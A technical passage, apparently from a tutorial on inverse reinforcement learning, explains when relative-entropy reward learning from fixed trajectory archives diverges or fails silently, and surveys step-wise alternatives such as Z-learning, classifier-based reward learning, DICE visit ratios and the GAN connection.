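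Checking the effective sample size and the largest weight's share can fail too. Suppose the sampler picks uniformly from a million outcomes, and the target puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss the important outcome. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000 and the largest share is 0.1%, the best possible values for a sample that size. Splitting the recordings in half and comparing the two learned rewards wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both halves would miss the same outcome.

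Averaging the correction U/π over the recordings can reveal missing trajectories. The true average over the sampling distribution is exactly 1, so the average over the recordings should be close to 1. For the robot with the left-foot habit, 1,000 recordings of 50 steps would usually give an average far below 1, because they include too few of the trajectories that need large corrections. The tilt has no equivalent check, because its true average is Z(θ), which the learner can estimate only from the same recordings.

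## When the samples do not cover the expert's behaviour

Missing trajectories can make the estimate inaccurate and can also keep the learner's reward weights from converging. Reweighting only produces weighted averages of the recorded feature counts. If every recorded trip includes at least one hard turn, no importance weights can bring the average below one. If the expert averages 0.5 hard turns per trip, the learner can't match that average, and its reward weights keep growing for as long as the search runs.

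### The condition for a finite answer

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. With two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the recordings' feature vectors. The slack allows any average inside a box around f̂.

The sampled dual ĝ(θ) has an upper bound exactly when the box and the hull share a point. The proof uses the correction ρ_j = U(τ_j)/π(τ_j) for each recording j and omits recordings whose correction is zero.

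Suppose first that the box and the hull share a point m. Because m is in the box, θ·f̂ − Σ ε_i|θ_i| is at most θ·m. Because m is an average of recordings, θ·m is at most M, the highest reward θ·f(τ_j) of any recording. The logarithm in ĝ is at least M + ln(ρ_min/N), where ρ_min is the smallest correction, because the highest-scoring recording is one of the terms inside it. Subtracting gives

ĝ(θ) ≤ ln(N/ρ_min) for every θ.

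Now suppose that they share no point. A flat surface then separates them, so there is a direction z and a gap δ > 0 such that z·b exceeds z·f(τ_j) by at least δ for every point b in the box and every recording j. Set θ = rz, with r positive. The lowest reward in the box is r(z·f̂ − Σ ε_i|z_i|), which is at least rδ above the reward of the best recording. Therefore

ĝ(rz) ≥ rδ − ln(average ρ_j),

and the right-hand side grows without limit as r increases. Meanwhile the factor exp(θ·f) moves all the weight to the recording furthest along z, or to a few recordings if they tie.

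In *Existence of maximum likelihood estimates in exponential random graph models*, Bayly, Khanna and Lindsey (2022) prove the corresponding theorem for statistical models of networks, which have the same exponential form but no slack. They also show that if the target lies on the edge of the hull, the objective has an upper bound that no finite θ reaches.

The samples can fail to cover the expert's behaviour even when the expert is within the recorded range on every feature. Suppose drivers are scored from 0 to 1 on speed and smoothness. Fast but rough novices score (1, 0), smooth but slow novices score (0, 1), and the rest score (0.4, 0.4). An expert at (0.9, 0.9) is within the range on both features, but the expert's scores add up to 1.8, and those of any weighted average of the novices add up to at most 1. Without slack, both reward weights grow together, and the fast and smooth novices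 end up with all the importance weight.

The problem becomes more likely as the number of features grows. A theorem by J. G. Wendel covers the favourable case in which the recordings scatter symmetrically around the target. With d features and no slack, 2d recordings then give an even chance that the hull contains the target. The ball-in-a-cup task has 290 features, so it would take 580 recordings, and more if the expert's averages are far from the novices'. Allowing slack reduces the number needed.

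Statisticians meet the same condition in empirical likelihood, a method that reweights data points to satisfy constraints on their averages. *Adjusted empirical likelihood with high-order precision* (2010) notes that the target often falls outside the hull in small samples. The usual response is to set the likelihood to zero, which doesn't distinguish a target just outside the hull from one far away. *Multinomial and empirical likelihood under convex constraints* (2014) raises the same concern about minimum discrimination information (another name for minimising relative entropy) when the method can only use outcomes that appear in the data.

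### Ten steps and fifty steps

In one version of the two-action example, the expert picks A 90% of the time and we sample 1,000 trajectories from a uniform policy. With a uniform baseline and no slack, the correct weight is θ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

With ten steps, the expert averages 9 A's. A uniform policy produces 9 or more in 11 of every 1,024 trajectories, about 1%, so the dual almost certainly has an upper bound. But 38% of sample sets contain no trajectory with ten A's. In those sets, the target is on the edge of the hull, and θ increases slowly without limit. With a step size of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the search would typically stop at a θ of about 6.1 and appear to have converged.

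With 50 steps, the expert averages 45 A's. The number of action sequences with at least 45 is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936,

out of 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.13 × 10¹⁵. A uniform policy therefore reaches the expert's average about once in 475 million trajectories. The highest count among 1,000 recordings is typically about 36, so the gradient never falls below 45 − 36 = 9. With a step size of 0.01, θ passes its correct value after about 20 steps and is above 90 after 1,000.

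A shrinking step size helps to stop θ from oscillating, but it can also make the search appear to have converged when the samples do not cover the expert's behaviour. If the step size is 0.1 divided by the iteration number, the changes in θ fall below 0.001 after about 900 iterations. The search then stops at θ ≈ 7.8, although the weighted average is still 9 A's short of the expert's.

### Adding the demonstrations to the samples

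Finn and colleagues had this problem with guided cost learning. They updated the cost using small random batches of demonstrations and samples, and found that without demonstrations among the samples, the objective "can become unbounded and frequently does in practice". Even a large stock of trajectories may not prevent this, because the few in one batch can miss the expert's behaviour.

Adding each batch of demonstrations to the corresponding batch of samples prevents this, because the hull then always contains the demonstrations' average. The argument also works for a neural network reward, because the average reward of the demonstrations can't exceed the reward of the best one, which is now included in the estimate of Z(θ).

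The drawback of adding the demonstrations to the samples is that the importance weights then depend on an estimate of the demonstrations' density. Finn and colleagues fitted a Gaussian, which did little harm on their point-mass test, but a fitted density can largely determine the result when the other samples are far from the expert's behaviour.

Suppose someone adds ten demonstrations to the 1,000 uniform trajectories of 50 steps and fits a policy that picks A with probability q. Near the solution, the demonstrations have almost all the weight, so the other samples hardly affect the average. A demonstration with m A's then has a weight proportional to exp(θm) / [q^m (1 − q)^(50−m)]. The weights are equal, and their average matches f̂, when

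θ = ln (q / (1 − q)).

The learned weight is the logarithm of the fitted policy's odds of choosing A. With q = 0.9 the learner gets the right answer, but one could compute that reward directly from the fitted policy, without the 1,000 non-expert trajectories. If the fitted density is too wide, with q = 0.8, the weight is about 1.5.

Leaving out the density correction is worse, because the demonstrations then count as if the baseline had produced them, which it would almost never do. The learned weight falls to about 0.4.

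### Other ways to keep the weights finite

The table shows several repairs applied to the same 50-step example, assuming that one recording has 36 A's, none has more, and lower counts appear in roughly their expected proportions.

| Repair | Learned θ |
|---|---|
| None | Grows without limit |
| Ten demonstrations added, density with q = 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Ten demonstrations added, density with q = 0.8 | 1.5 |
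| Ten demonstrations added, no density correction | 0.4 |
| Slack of 10 A's | 1.4 |
| Penalty ½λθ², with λ = 4 | 2.3 |
| Penalty ½λθ², with λ = 1 | 9.0 |
| Stopping after 100 steps of size 0.01 | 9.5 |

A large enough slack extends the box to the hull. Here the slack has to exceed 9 A's. The formula that Boularias and colleagues print gives only about 2.6 for ten demonstrations and δ = 0.05, so the weight would still diverge. The standard form gives 21.5, which is more than the gap of 20 between the expert and the baseline, so the learner would return a reward of zero. A slack of 10 avoids both problems, but the result still depends on chance in the sampling. It gives θ ≈ 1.4 here and would give θ ≈ 0.85 with unlimited samples.

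*Likelihood-based Inference for Exponential-Family Random Graph Models via Linear Programming* (Krivitsky, Kuvelkar and Hunter, 2022) describes a related repair for network models. The procedure moves the target towards the centre of the samples until it lies inside their hull, fits the model to this easier target and draws new samples from the fitted model. It repeats these steps until the hull contains the original target twice in a row.

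This works because the learner draws new samples. In the 50-step example, an intermediate target of 35 A's corresponds to a policy that picks A 70% of the time. That policy reaches 45 A's about once in 1,400 trajectories, instead of once in 475 million. A learner with a fixed archive can move the target but can't draw new samples, so it ends up with a reward for a weaker expert.

*Empirical Likelihood Weighted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2020) describes another option, which is to add two artificial points that enlarge the hull without changing the data's average. For reward learning, an artificial point would be a trajectory with made-up feature counts that may be impossible in the real environment. It would also need a baseline probability, and counting it as one recording among a thousand would greatly overstate how often the baseline behaves like the expert.

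A penalty on the squared length of θ always gives a finite answer, because it eventually grows faster than the reward of the demonstrations. But when the target lies outside the hull, the strength of the penalty determines the size of the reward. In the example, θ is close to 9/λ for small λ. Setting λ = 4 gives nearly the right weight, but the recordings provide no reason to prefer it to λ = 1.

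Finn and colleagues found that norm penalties were often insufficient for neural networks, because parameters of similar size can have very different effects on the cost. They penalised sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory, and demonstrations whose cost doesn't fall steadily. In simulation, the robot failed to insert the peg without the first penalty, and the second improved results in three of four settings. These penalties rely on an assumption about the task, which is reasonable for reaching a target but less so for a task with no single end point.

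Early stopping also keeps θ finite, but the number of steps then determines the reward. Mehrdad and colleagues report a similar problem with Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method, which stops when a scaling factor passes a threshold, whether or not the cost weights have settled. By the last iterations its weights were much larger than necessary, and the method had lost sensitivity to some features. Their evidence covers one stopping rule in a few simulations, but the lesson applies to any search whose weights are still growing when it stops.

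With several features, stopping early may still recover a useful direction for θ, as in the racetrack and gridworld tasks, where many reward scales lead to the same plan. The relative sizes of the weights are much less reliable, because the weight on a feature that the recordings can't match keeps growing while the other weights settle.

### Failures that give no warning

Divergence is at least detectable, because the feature counts never match. In other cases the feature counts match and the weights are finite, but the reward is still wrong.

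The simplest example is a feature that never varies in the recordings. If neither the recorded drivers nor the expert crashed, every set of weights gives the correct average of zero crashes. The data can't determine the weight on crashing, and a search that starts at zero leaves it at or near zero. Bayly and colleagues prove more generally that changing θ along a direction in which the features never vary doesn't change the likelihood.

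The learner also cannot separate the weights of features that always vary together. If louder engines always go with higher speeds in the recordings, it can determine the combined effect of noise and speed but not the weight of each. The separate weights matter if someone later uses the reward for an electric car.

Slack in the constraints can prevent the method from learning about rare events, even with unlimited recordings. Suppose the baseline crashes once in 5,000 trips and the expert never does. The gap in average crashes per trip is 0.0002, which is smaller than any realistic slack, so the baseline already satisfies the constraint and the weight on crashes is zero. The method can learn a penalty for crashes only if the baseline crashes often enough for the gap to exceed the slack.

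Another failure goes unnoticed until someone optimises the learned reward. The learner estimates the partition function from a finite and often small set of trajectories, so trajectories outside that set can have a higher probability under the learned model than the demonstration does. Mehrdad and colleagues point this out and consider it typical of all methods built on the exponential model.

For example, a robot might learn to carry a full cup from recordings in which nobody moved fast enough to spill. If the expert moved faster than the novices on average, the learned reward will favour speed, but the recordings give no basis for penalising spills. A planner that maximises this reward will run the arm at full speed. This can happen even when the learner has matched every recorded average and its importance weights are well balanced.

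If the planner also has to learn from the archive, its errors make this worse. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of reinforcement learning from fixed data, explains that such learners can assign unrealistically high values to actions that the data rarely or never contain. The usual remedy is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value, roughly proportional to 1/√n for an action recorded n times in a state. This would make the planner avoid untested speeds, but it wouldn't teach the robot that spilling is bad.

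### What the non-expert trajectories must contain

Lazzati and colleagues study how much a learner can know from two datasets, one of expert behaviour and one from another policy. They judge a reward by its incompatibility with the expert, which is how much more of that reward the best policy would earn than the expert does. An incompatibility of zero means the expert is optimal for that reward.

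They prove that even infinitely many recordings may not determine this quantity. In their example, an agent has two actions in its starting state. The first always leads to a state with no reward. The second leads either there or to a state with a reward of 1, depending on the environment. The expert and the other policy both always choose the first.

If the second action also leads to the worthless state, the expert is optimal and the incompatibility is 0. If it leads to the rewarding state, the expert misses one unit of reward and the incompatibility is 1. The recordings are identical in both environments, so no algorithm can use them to tell the environments apart.

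Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute two values for each reward, the lowest and highest incompatibility among all environments that agree with the data. A wide gap means that the reward's incompatibility depends on actions nobody recorded. In the example, the two values are 0 and 1. The relative entropy method gives a single reward with no such range.

If the only data come from an expert who always chooses the same action in each state, the only rewards certain to fit are the few that give the expert's action the highest immediate reward in every state the expert visits. A reward under which the expert accepts less now for a larger gain later isn't certain to fit, because an unrecorded action might have led to an even larger gain. Recordings of other actions can rule out some of those possibilities.

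The number of non-expert trajectories the algorithm needs grows in proportion to 1/d_min, where d_min is the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and time step that the non-expert policy can produce. If there are 1,000 such combinations and the rarest appears in one trajectory in 1,000, about 9,900 trajectories are enough to see all of them with 95% probability. Estimating the dynamics accurately requires more trajectories. The results also apply only to problems with a small, finite number of states.

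Their theorem doesn't require the non-expert data to cover the expert's behaviour. The algorithm measures the expert's return directly from the demonstrations and uses the other data only to learn what different actions would do. The relative entropy method has a stricter data requirement, because a weighted average of the recorded trajectories' features must reach the expert's feature counts.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives conditions for recovering the reward itself. Its bound uses a chosen normalisation policy, and the recorded policy must cover the actions the normalisation policy takes and the states it visits in the long run. If the normalisation policy is uniform, recordings of careful people are unlikely to meet this condition, however many there are.

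The non-expert trajectories should therefore include mistakes and alternatives as well as near-successes. For the cup-carrying robot, some movements should be close to the expert's and some fast enough to cause a spill. If the fast movements are too dangerous to record, a designer can manually add a penalty for spilling.

### Checks before using a learned reward

The first check can come before any learning. Following Krivitsky and colleagues, a linear program can test whether the hull reaches the target. With slack included, it finds the direction z and number s that maximise

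z·f̂ − Σ ε_i|z_i| − s,

subject to z·f(τ_j) ≤ s for every recording and −1 ≤ z_i ≤ 1 for every feature. If the maximum is positive, the reward weights will diverge. The solution z also shows which combination of features is missing. For the fast and smooth drivers without slack, it is (1, 1), so the archive needs drivers who are both at once. Krivitsky and colleagues suggest testing a point slightly further from the centre than the real target, which also catches targets close to the edge.

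The next step is to look for features that are constant in the recordings or are exact linear combinations of others. Both produce zero eigenvalues in the covariance matrix of the feature counts. Very small eigenvalues also matter, because a handful of recordings may determine the weights in those directions. Someone who knows the task should also list important events that no feature measures, since these don't show up in the matrix.

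After learning, the weighted averages should differ from f̂ by no more than their slacks, and running the search ten times longer should barely change θ. It also helps to count the recordings whose learned reward is at least as high as the demonstrations' average. About 11 in 1,000 reach that average in the ten-step example, and none do in the 50-step example. If only two or three reach it, the result depends heavily on them, and removing each in turn shows by how much.

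The most informative check is to optimise the reward and examine the resulting behaviour, as Mehrdad and colleagues do at each step of their search. The comparison with the demonstrations should include feature counts as well as total reward, because two very different trajectories can have the same total. Some difference is normal. In the two-action example, a planner that maximises the reward always picks A, while the expert picks A 90% of the time. Feature counts outside the range of all the recordings and demonstrations are a concern, because the reward is an extrapolation there.

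This last check needs a simulator or cautious trials on the real system. With only recorded data, one can instead plan in a model fitted to the recordings and count how often the planned actions appear in similar recorded states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that data contain no information about what to do in states the recorded policy never visits. If the plan depends on such states, the model's predictions there are guesses, and new trajectories are needed before anyone relies on the reward.

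## Methods that avoid weighting whole trajectories

Treating the whole trajectory as the unit of data makes importance weights uneven over long horizons and rules out combinations of steps that nobody recorded. Methods that work with single steps can join the start of one recording to the end of another if both pass through the same state, or through states similar enough that a fitted function generalizes between them.

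### Computing the partition function backwards

The partition function Z(θ) is the baseline's average of exp(θ·f(τ)), and a learner can compute it one step at a time. As before, let β(s) be the average, under the baseline, of the exponential of the reward still to come from state s. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the first step's reward factors out, and the rest depends only on the state that the step leads to. Without discounting, this gives

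β(s) = Σ U(a | s) exp(θ·φ(s, a)) Σ T(s′ | s, a) β(s′),

where the sums run over actions and next states. After the last step β is 1, and Z(θ) is the average of β over the starting states. The equation is linear in β, whereas the usual planning equation contains a maximum over actions. It belongs to linearly solvable control, a class of problems that Todorov introduced in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* and developed in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009).

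In the two-action example, each step multiplies β by (1 + exp θ)/2, so H steps give the same Z(θ) as the direct sum.

The learner can fit β from recorded transitions. For a transition from s to s′ by action a, it computes

(U(a | s) / π(a | s)) exp(θ·φ(s, a)) β(s′)

from its current estimate of β, and moves β(s) a little towards the result. Todorov calls a version of this update Z-learning. The importance correction covers one action instead of fifty.

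In the 50-step example with 1,000 uniform trajectories, the expert picks A 90% of the time. At θ = ln 9 the true factor is 5 per step, and the 50,000 recorded steps estimate it to within about 0.4%. Over 50 steps the error in Z grows to about 18%, but the estimated average number of A's is typically within 0.04 of the correct 45. With whole-trajectory weights, matching a single draw from P took 55 billion recorded trajectories. The recursion works even though the archive contains no trajectory with 45 A's, because it only requires enough individual A and B steps.

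This example is unusually easy because the state never changes. In a real task the learner must estimate β for every state, so it needs either repeated visits to each state or a function that generalises between states. If it keeps a table and averages over the next states recorded after each action, the result is the same as planning with transition frequencies estimated from the data. Those frequencies are inaccurate when there is little data.

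The recursion also still alters the transition probabilities. In Todorov's problems this is deliberate, because the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state, with a relative entropy penalty. The controls must be able to cause the same transitions as the noise, which Todorov acknowledges is a significant limitation. A drone that the wind can push sideways, but whose motors can't, would not meet this requirement.

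But a learner that works step by step can correct the problem, which trajectory weights could not. It replaces the equation for β with

V(s) = ln Σ U(a | s) exp(θ·φ(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)).

This is the causal entropy model with a baseline policy. To estimate the inner average, the learner needs either several recordings of similar states and actions or a regression that predicts that average.

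### Fitting the values first

A learner that adjusts θ directly has to solve the recursion again after every update. Dvijotham and Todorov avoid this by fitting the values and computing the reward afterwards. In their setting, the reward r(s) depends only on the state. Write V(s) for ln β(s) and b(s′ | s) for the baseline's transition probabilities. The expert moves to s′ with probability

b(s′ | s) exp(V(s′)) / Σ b(x | s) exp(V(x)), summed over possible next states x.

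If the baseline goes left or right equally often and the expert goes left three times in four, V is ln 3 higher on the left. Finding the V that makes the expert's transitions most probable is a concave problem with no planning inside it. The recursion then gives the reward:

r(s) = V(s) − ln Σ b(x | s) exp(V(x)).

On gridworlds with random outcomes, Dvijotham and Todorov got the same result as the maximum entropy method about 20 times faster. The inferred policy's cost was 6% above optimal on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above optimal on a grid of size 40, even though the expert was solving an ordinary decision problem rather than a linearly solvable one.

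These tests used the expert's exact visit frequencies, as if there were unlimited demonstrations. A separate test used limited data from a task in which a pendulum had to swing at constant speed. With 12,000 transitions, a table of values did "quite poorly". Values were recovered much more accurately with ten smooth functions, whose positions and widths the learner adjusted to the data. The method also takes the passive dynamics as given. If only an archive were available, someone would have to estimate them from the non-expert trajectories.

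Osa and colleagues add that a value function may be useful only under dynamics similar to those it was learned under, while a reward can carry over to new dynamics. Dvijotham and Todorov do recover a reward, but any error in the values or the passive dynamics causes an error in that reward.

### Learning a reward with a classifier

Let e(s′ | s) be the expert's transition probabilities. Taking logarithms in the formula above, and allowing for a discount factor γ, gives

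ln [e(s′ | s) / b(s′ | s)] = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, estimates the left-hand side without modelling either distribution. Suppose a classifier receives a mixture of N_e expert transitions and N_b baseline transitions, and outputs the probability D that a given transition came from the expert. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two frequencies is

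e(s, s′) / b(s, s′) = (N_b / N_e) × D / (1 − D).

For example, ten demonstrations and 1,000 uniform trajectories of 50 steps would contain about these numbers of steps:

| Action | Expert steps | Baseline steps | D / (1 − D) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 25,000 | 0.018 | 1.8 |
| B | 50 | 25,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

The difference between the logarithms of the two ratios is ln 9 ≈ 2.20, which is the correct reward weight. Its standard error is about 0.15, and nearly all of that comes from the small number of expert steps. The horizon matters only because longer recordings contain more steps.

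In general the expert also visits different states from the baseline, so Uchibe uses two classifiers:

1. The first separates the expert's states from the baseline's, which gives ln [e(s) / b(s)].
2. The second separates transitions. Its log-odds must equal the first classifier's log-odds plus r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where r and V are neural networks.
3. After training, the network r is the learned reward.

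The data consist only of pairs of successive states, so the method doesn't require the recorded people's actions or the probabilities of those actions. But the expert and baseline data must overlap. If the expert reaches states that the baseline never does, a flexible classifier can separate those states from the baseline data perfectly, and the estimated ratio grows without limit.

Uchibe tested the method on six Atari games with 1.5 million frames of human play. A random player lost too early to provide useful baseline data, so Uchibe took each state from the human games, applied a random action and recorded the next state. The human and baseline data therefore contain the same starting states, but this procedure requires a simulator that can return to any state, so it can't be used with only an archive of trajectories.

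Policies trained on the learned reward did worse than policies trained on the real game score, although in two games they slightly beat the human players when they also started from the learned values. The path integral method did extremely badly, which Uchibe thinks may be because sums over whole trajectories vary so much. But its comparison trajectories came from the same one-step deviations, so this result is weak evidence about trajectory weighting with properly recorded episodes.

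A second test, closer to having a fixed archive, used the board game Reversi, with 100,000 transitions from winners of games between three fixed players and 100,000 from games between two random players. The classifier method took about 4.5 hours to learn a reward, compared with 38.5 hours for a model-based maximum entropy method and 1.7 hours for the path integral method. Policies trained on the classifier and maximum entropy rewards performed about equally well, and those trained on the path integral reward were slightly worse. Uchibe's main reservation is that the learned reward and values "severely depend" on the choice of baseline data, which is also true of the relative entropy method.

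### What the classifier makes of luck

Classifying transitions does not solve the problem of random outcomes. Take the earlier gamble between a certain reward of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 4. An expert who follows the causal model with θ = 1 produces these frequencies:

| Next state | Baseline frequency | Expert frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.646 | 1.29 |
| Win | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.71 |
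| Lose | 0.45 | 0.319 | 0.71 |

The classifier method would give winning and losing the same value, although their rewards differ by 4. The expert can choose whether to gamble but not whether to win, so the ratio is the same for both outcomes.

Classifying actions avoids this error. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe every reward that fits an expert who chooses actions with probabilities e(a | s) and has a preference for randomness of strength λ:

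R(s, a) = λ ln e(a | s) + h(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′), for any function h.

The last two terms are potential shaping, so someone has to choose among these rewards. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* instead fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen normalisation policy. With that average set to zero and λ set to 1, the procedure is:

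1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action, which gives ln e(a | s).
2. Solve Q(s, a) = ln e(a | s) + γ × (the average of Q at the next step), where the normalisation policy chooses the next action. Standard regression methods can do this from recorded transitions.
3. Subtract from Q(s, a) its average over actions in that state, again under the normalisation policy. The result is the reward.

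Step 2 takes an ordinary average over next states, with no exponential, so a lucky outcome gets no extra weight. In the gamble, the method gives the risky action a reward of ln(0.354/0.646) ≈ −0.6 relative to the safe one, which is the true difference in expected reward, 0.4 − 1.

The paper also proves that, for a fixed environment and discount factor, ln e(a | s) by itself gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. Choosing a normalisation matters only for other purposes, such as interpreting the reward or using it under new dynamics. But the classifier has to estimate the probabilities of actions the expert rarely takes, and the logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities.

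### Ratios of visits

Researchers in offline imitation learning often need only a policy, not a reward. Many of them estimate how much more often a good policy would visit each state-action pair than it appears in the recordings. This ratio is w(s, a) = d(s, a)/m(s, a), where d(s, a) is the policy's discounted visit frequency and m(s, a) is the pair's frequency in the recordings. Methods that estimate this ratio are known as DICE, for distribution correction estimation.

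At any given step, this kind of ratio is the average trajectory weight, up to that step, across all the recordings that reach the pair. Two recordings may reach the same junction by different routes, one with a weight of 100 and the other with a weight of 0.01. The visit ratio at the junction depends only on the average, so the differences between routes average out and the learner never has to multiply the separate factors.

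In the A/B example, the state never changes, so w is the same at any horizon and does not become more uneven. But if the state includes a count of the A's so far, a state with 45 A's after 50 steps is about 98 million times more common under the expert than under the uniform policy. The ratio is then as extreme as the trajectory weight, because the state stores almost everything that matters about the history.

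The frequencies d must also be possible in the real environment. They have to satisfy the flow condition

Σ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ₀(s) + γ Σ T(s | x, a′) d(x, a′),

where ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. The left-hand sum runs over actions and the right-hand sum over all previous states x and actions a′. In words, visits to a state come either from episodes that start there or from transitions into it. Because the condition contains the true dynamics, an exact solution can't make good luck more likely than it is.

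Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, use this framework to learn from one expert who performs well, another who is safe but perhaps slow, and a larger unlabelled set of recordings. Without the safety part, the calculation is:

1. Train a classifier to estimate k(s, a), the ratio of the good expert's visits to the recorded visits.
2. Give each state a multiplier ν(s) for its flow condition. For given multipliers, the best ratio is w(s, a) = exp(ln k(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s) − 1).
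3. Choose ν to minimise the average of w over the recordings plus (1 − γ) times the average of ν over the starting states.

A learner can then train a policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by w. The formula in step 2 resembles Uchibe's, with ln k in place of the reward. For safety, Seo and colleagues add a term that raises w for pairs within the safe expert's range, so the policy can take the fast expert's route where the safe expert has also been.

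They replace the average E[ν(s′)] with ν(s′) at the one recorded next state. When transitions are random, this brings back some of the distortion from luck, because a transition that happened to end well gets a larger weight than one that ended badly after the same action.

Coverage is still necessary. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that the reconstruction works only if every state-action pair under evaluation appears in the logged data. This is a weaker requirement than having whole trajectories like the expert's, but ratios cannot make up for actions missing from the data. Seo and colleagues included both experts' demonstrations in the unlabelled set, so in their experiments it always contained the demonstrated pairs. The method substantially outperformed its rivals on a simulated safety benchmark and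 on a real mobile robot trained from human teleoperation.

*Learning from Observation* (2025) describes variants that need only the expert's states, along with other recordings of any quality that include actions.

Visit ratios don't always give the best policy. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a single number can be used to rank behaviour but doesn't show what went wrong. They trained policies with short text labels describing progress, the quality of the action and how to correct it. Across eight simulated control tasks, their methods consistently outperformed DemoDICE, which uses visit ratios, and a method that weights actions with a classifier. But the labels came from a hand-built generator that used task-specific measurements, such as the distance to an object, so they gave the policy extra information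 about the task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the visit ratios were inaccurate.

### The link with adversarial networks

Guided cost learning keeps whole-trajectory weights but updates the sampler so that the weights stay fairly even. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proved that this is also a form of classification. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which produces samples, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample is real.

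If the generator produces trajectories with density q(τ), Finn and colleagues use the discriminator

D(τ) = [exp(R(τ)) / Z] / [exp(R(τ)) / Z + q(τ)],

where R(τ) is the learned reward and Z is a number that the discriminator also learns. The equivalence has three parts:

1. The Z that minimises the discriminator's error is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, from an equal mixture of demonstrations and generated trajectories.
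2. With that Z, the gradient for the reward is the same as in guided cost learning. This holds if the current model stands in for the unknown density of the demonstrations, and if the learner holds the importance weights' denominators fixed while differentiating.
3. The generator's loss is ln Z, minus its average reward, plus the average of ln q(τ). Minimising it means seeking reward while staying random, which is how guided cost learning improves its controller.

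The reward can be recovered because the discriminator includes q(τ). Suppose a task has a single step, the expert picks action A 90% of the time and action B otherwise, and the generator has learned to do the same. An ordinary discriminator then outputs one half for both actions and contains no information about the reward. In the discriminator that includes q(τ), an output of one half means exp(R)/Z = q, so the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 ≈ 2.20. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a widely used method, has an ordinary discriminator, and Finn and colleagues point out that its users therefore keep the policy and discard the discriminator.

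### What is lost without fresh samples

With a fixed archive, the generator can't change. In the 50-step A/B example, a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories can separate the demonstrations from the uniform trajectories perfectly, so the weight on A grows without limit, as in the relative entropy method. If the generator could be updated, it would produce more A's, and the next round of training would correct the weight. Uchibe's classifier avoids the problem in this example because single steps from the two sets overlap, but it would have the same problem if they didn't.

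Uchibe suggested using the learned reward to generate new baseline transitions. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* later combined a similar log-ratio step with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Fresh samples also show what the learned policy does after a mistake. A policy trained only on recordings may drift slightly from the expert's path into states for which it has little data, make a larger mistake there and drift further. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats such compounding errors as unavoidable in fully offline imitation. In the paper's method, the learner regularly runs its current policy and uses the new trajectories to update the reward, so it can learn to recover from mistakes.

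This takes a lot of interaction. On four simulated robots, the learner needed roughly 0.7 to 1.5 million steps (140 to 299 rounds of 5,000) to reach 90% of expert performance, even with the help of expert data added to its own. Wu and colleagues' final method reduces exploration further by keeping the policy close to the recorded data, but it still collects new trajectories in every round.
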